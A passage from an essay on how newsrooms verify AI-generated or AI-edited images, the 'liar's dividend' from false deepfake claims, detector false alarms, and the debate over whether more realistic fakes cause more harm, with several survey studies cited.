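The sharpened picture of Alex Pretti is harder to classify as real or fake, because the shooting was real but the software had changed the object in his hand. An editor then needs to know which parts AI changed and whether the story depends on them. For example, blurring a family photograph does not affect a story about a football game. But an AI tool may redraw more than the user asked it to, so a newsroom should still use the unedited version if it can get one.

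Sometimes the date an image appeared online is enough to disprove a claim about it, whether or not the image is AI-generated. In May 2026, people shared a picture of a huge crowd as a photograph of that month's Unite the Kingdom march in Britain. The picture contained a SynthID watermark, but it had also been online since at least February, as Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* noted.

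### Why checks of the source hold up better

Suppose 10% of the pictures a newsroom receives are fake, 80% of the fakes have a visible fault, and genuine pictures never do. A picture that looks fine then has only about a 2% chance of being fake. If generators improve until only 10% of fakes have a visible fault, that chance rises to about 9%. This is close to the 10% chance for any picture the newsroom receives, so an editor learns almost nothing from finding no fault. An editor who learned the job when faults were common may still feel reassured by a picture that looks fine.

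How realistic a fake looks matters much less when checking the source, because a newspaper's archive or an independent livestream contradicts a perfect fake as clearly as a clumsy one.

Source checks also have weaknesses. They work best when independent evidence exists, but Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *When seeing is no longer believing* that investigators face shrinking access to footage, rising costs and better fakes. The evidence must also come from a source the forger does not control, which matters more as supporting clips and messages become easier to generate.

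### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend grows as convincing fakes become common, even if nobody reasons badly.

Suppose 5% of mayors take bribes, and genuine video emerges of one in five of those who do. If one honest mayor in a thousand appears in a convincing deepfake of a bribe, about 91% of mayors who appear in bribery videos are guilty. If deepfakes become twenty times as common, and nobody can tell them from real videos, the figure falls to 34%. The genuine videos are as accurate as before, but a viewer who knows only that a video exists should now believe it less, so a guilty mayor benefits from fakes that other people made of other mayors.

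In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured how much politicians gain from such denials. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who saw reports of real political scandals and hypothetical responses from the politicians involved. Falsely calling the story misinformation won a politician more support than apologising or staying silent. The false claim worked whether the politician stressed uncertainty about the facts or urged supporters to rally against opponents. It worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

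The result for video is encouraging but may not last. It predates tools like Veo 3 and comes from a time when most people had good reason to think that a realistic video of a politician was genuine.

In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine clip of Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Union official, speaking about climate policy. Some participants then read an invented fact-check that called the clip a deepfake, and others read one that said only that the clip contained inaccurate claims. Both fact-checks made the clip seem less credible, and the effect was still there three days later, but neither changed people's support for the policy.

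Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, yet it reduced the clip's credibility just as much. Raising doubt may be enough, even if people don't fully accept the accusation. People who thought climate change was urgent were the most affected at first, so the effect did not come simply from opponents hearing what they wanted to hear.

Schiff and her colleagues asked about support for a politician after a scandal, while Hameleers and Marquart asked whether a video was credible and whether people still supported a policy. A video can lose some credibility without much political effect, particularly if people formed their views on the subject long before. Falsely calling a video fake seems more likely to work in a bribery scandal, where the video may be the only evidence.

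Detector errors can make false claims that a real video is fake more persuasive. During the Iran war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a genuine video of himself in a café to disprove rumours of his death. NewsGuard found that users replied with a result from the detector Hive giving a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and that some treated this as proof he was dead. Someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that blurred the background. Other images of the café confirmed that the video was authentic, and were better evidence than a second detector score would have been.

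False alarms do political harm that an accuracy figure doesn't measure. General warnings about deepfakes can do similar harm, because Clark and Lewandowsky found that they also weakened the effect of a real confession. A politician defending a genuine recording is better off with the original file and other people's footage of the same event.

### Whether better fakes do more harm

Some researchers doubt that the quality of fakes matters much. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that false material was already plentiful, but most people saw little of it because they got their news from mainstream sources. A small minority who wanted such material consumed most of it, and producing more would not make other people want it or bring it to their attention. Forgers could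 already make realistic fakes with ordinary software, but they often used an old photograph with a false caption because it worked well enough.

Much of the evidence since 2025 supports them. The fake Telegraph page that reached Pakistan's Senate misspelt "Pakistan", the picture in the US Senate included a headless man, and the clip on German television had a watermark, so none of these fakes had to be good to get through. In Dan's experiment and the Irish one, more sophisticated fakes did not reliably do more damage to a politician's reputation. AI-generated material made up only a small part of Drolsbach and colleagues' sample of misleading posts on X.

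Other evidence fits their argument less well. After the researchers adjusted for follower counts, the AI posts in that sample spread somewhat further than other misleading posts. The accounts that ISD tracked during the Iran war also drew huge audiences with regular AI-generated posts. This suggests that cheap production can matter when a platform's algorithm promotes accounts that constantly post striking pictures. But views do not show that people believed the material, and these accounts might have done nearly as well with recycled footage.

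The argument is weakest where a trusted intermediary is involved. An evening news programme can show a fabrication to viewers who weren't looking for one. The demand that matters there is the editor's demand for a picture of an event that no camera recorded, which AI meets unusually well. The quality of a fake can also affect how many people see it, because an editor who would reject a clumsy fake may broadcast a good one to millions, even if viewers would have found both equally persuasive.

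The added harm from better fakes is therefore likely to come mainly from deceiving people who do check for them. An editor who relies on visible faults will miss more fakes each year, while one who traces every clip to its source should miss few more than before, at least where independent evidence exists.

Nobody has yet measured whether the harm has grown as generators have improved. Few of the best-known fakes of 2025 and 2026 would have passed a competent check of the source, which suggests that quality is not yet the main problem. However, the people who compile these cases might also have missed any fakes good enough to pass such a check.
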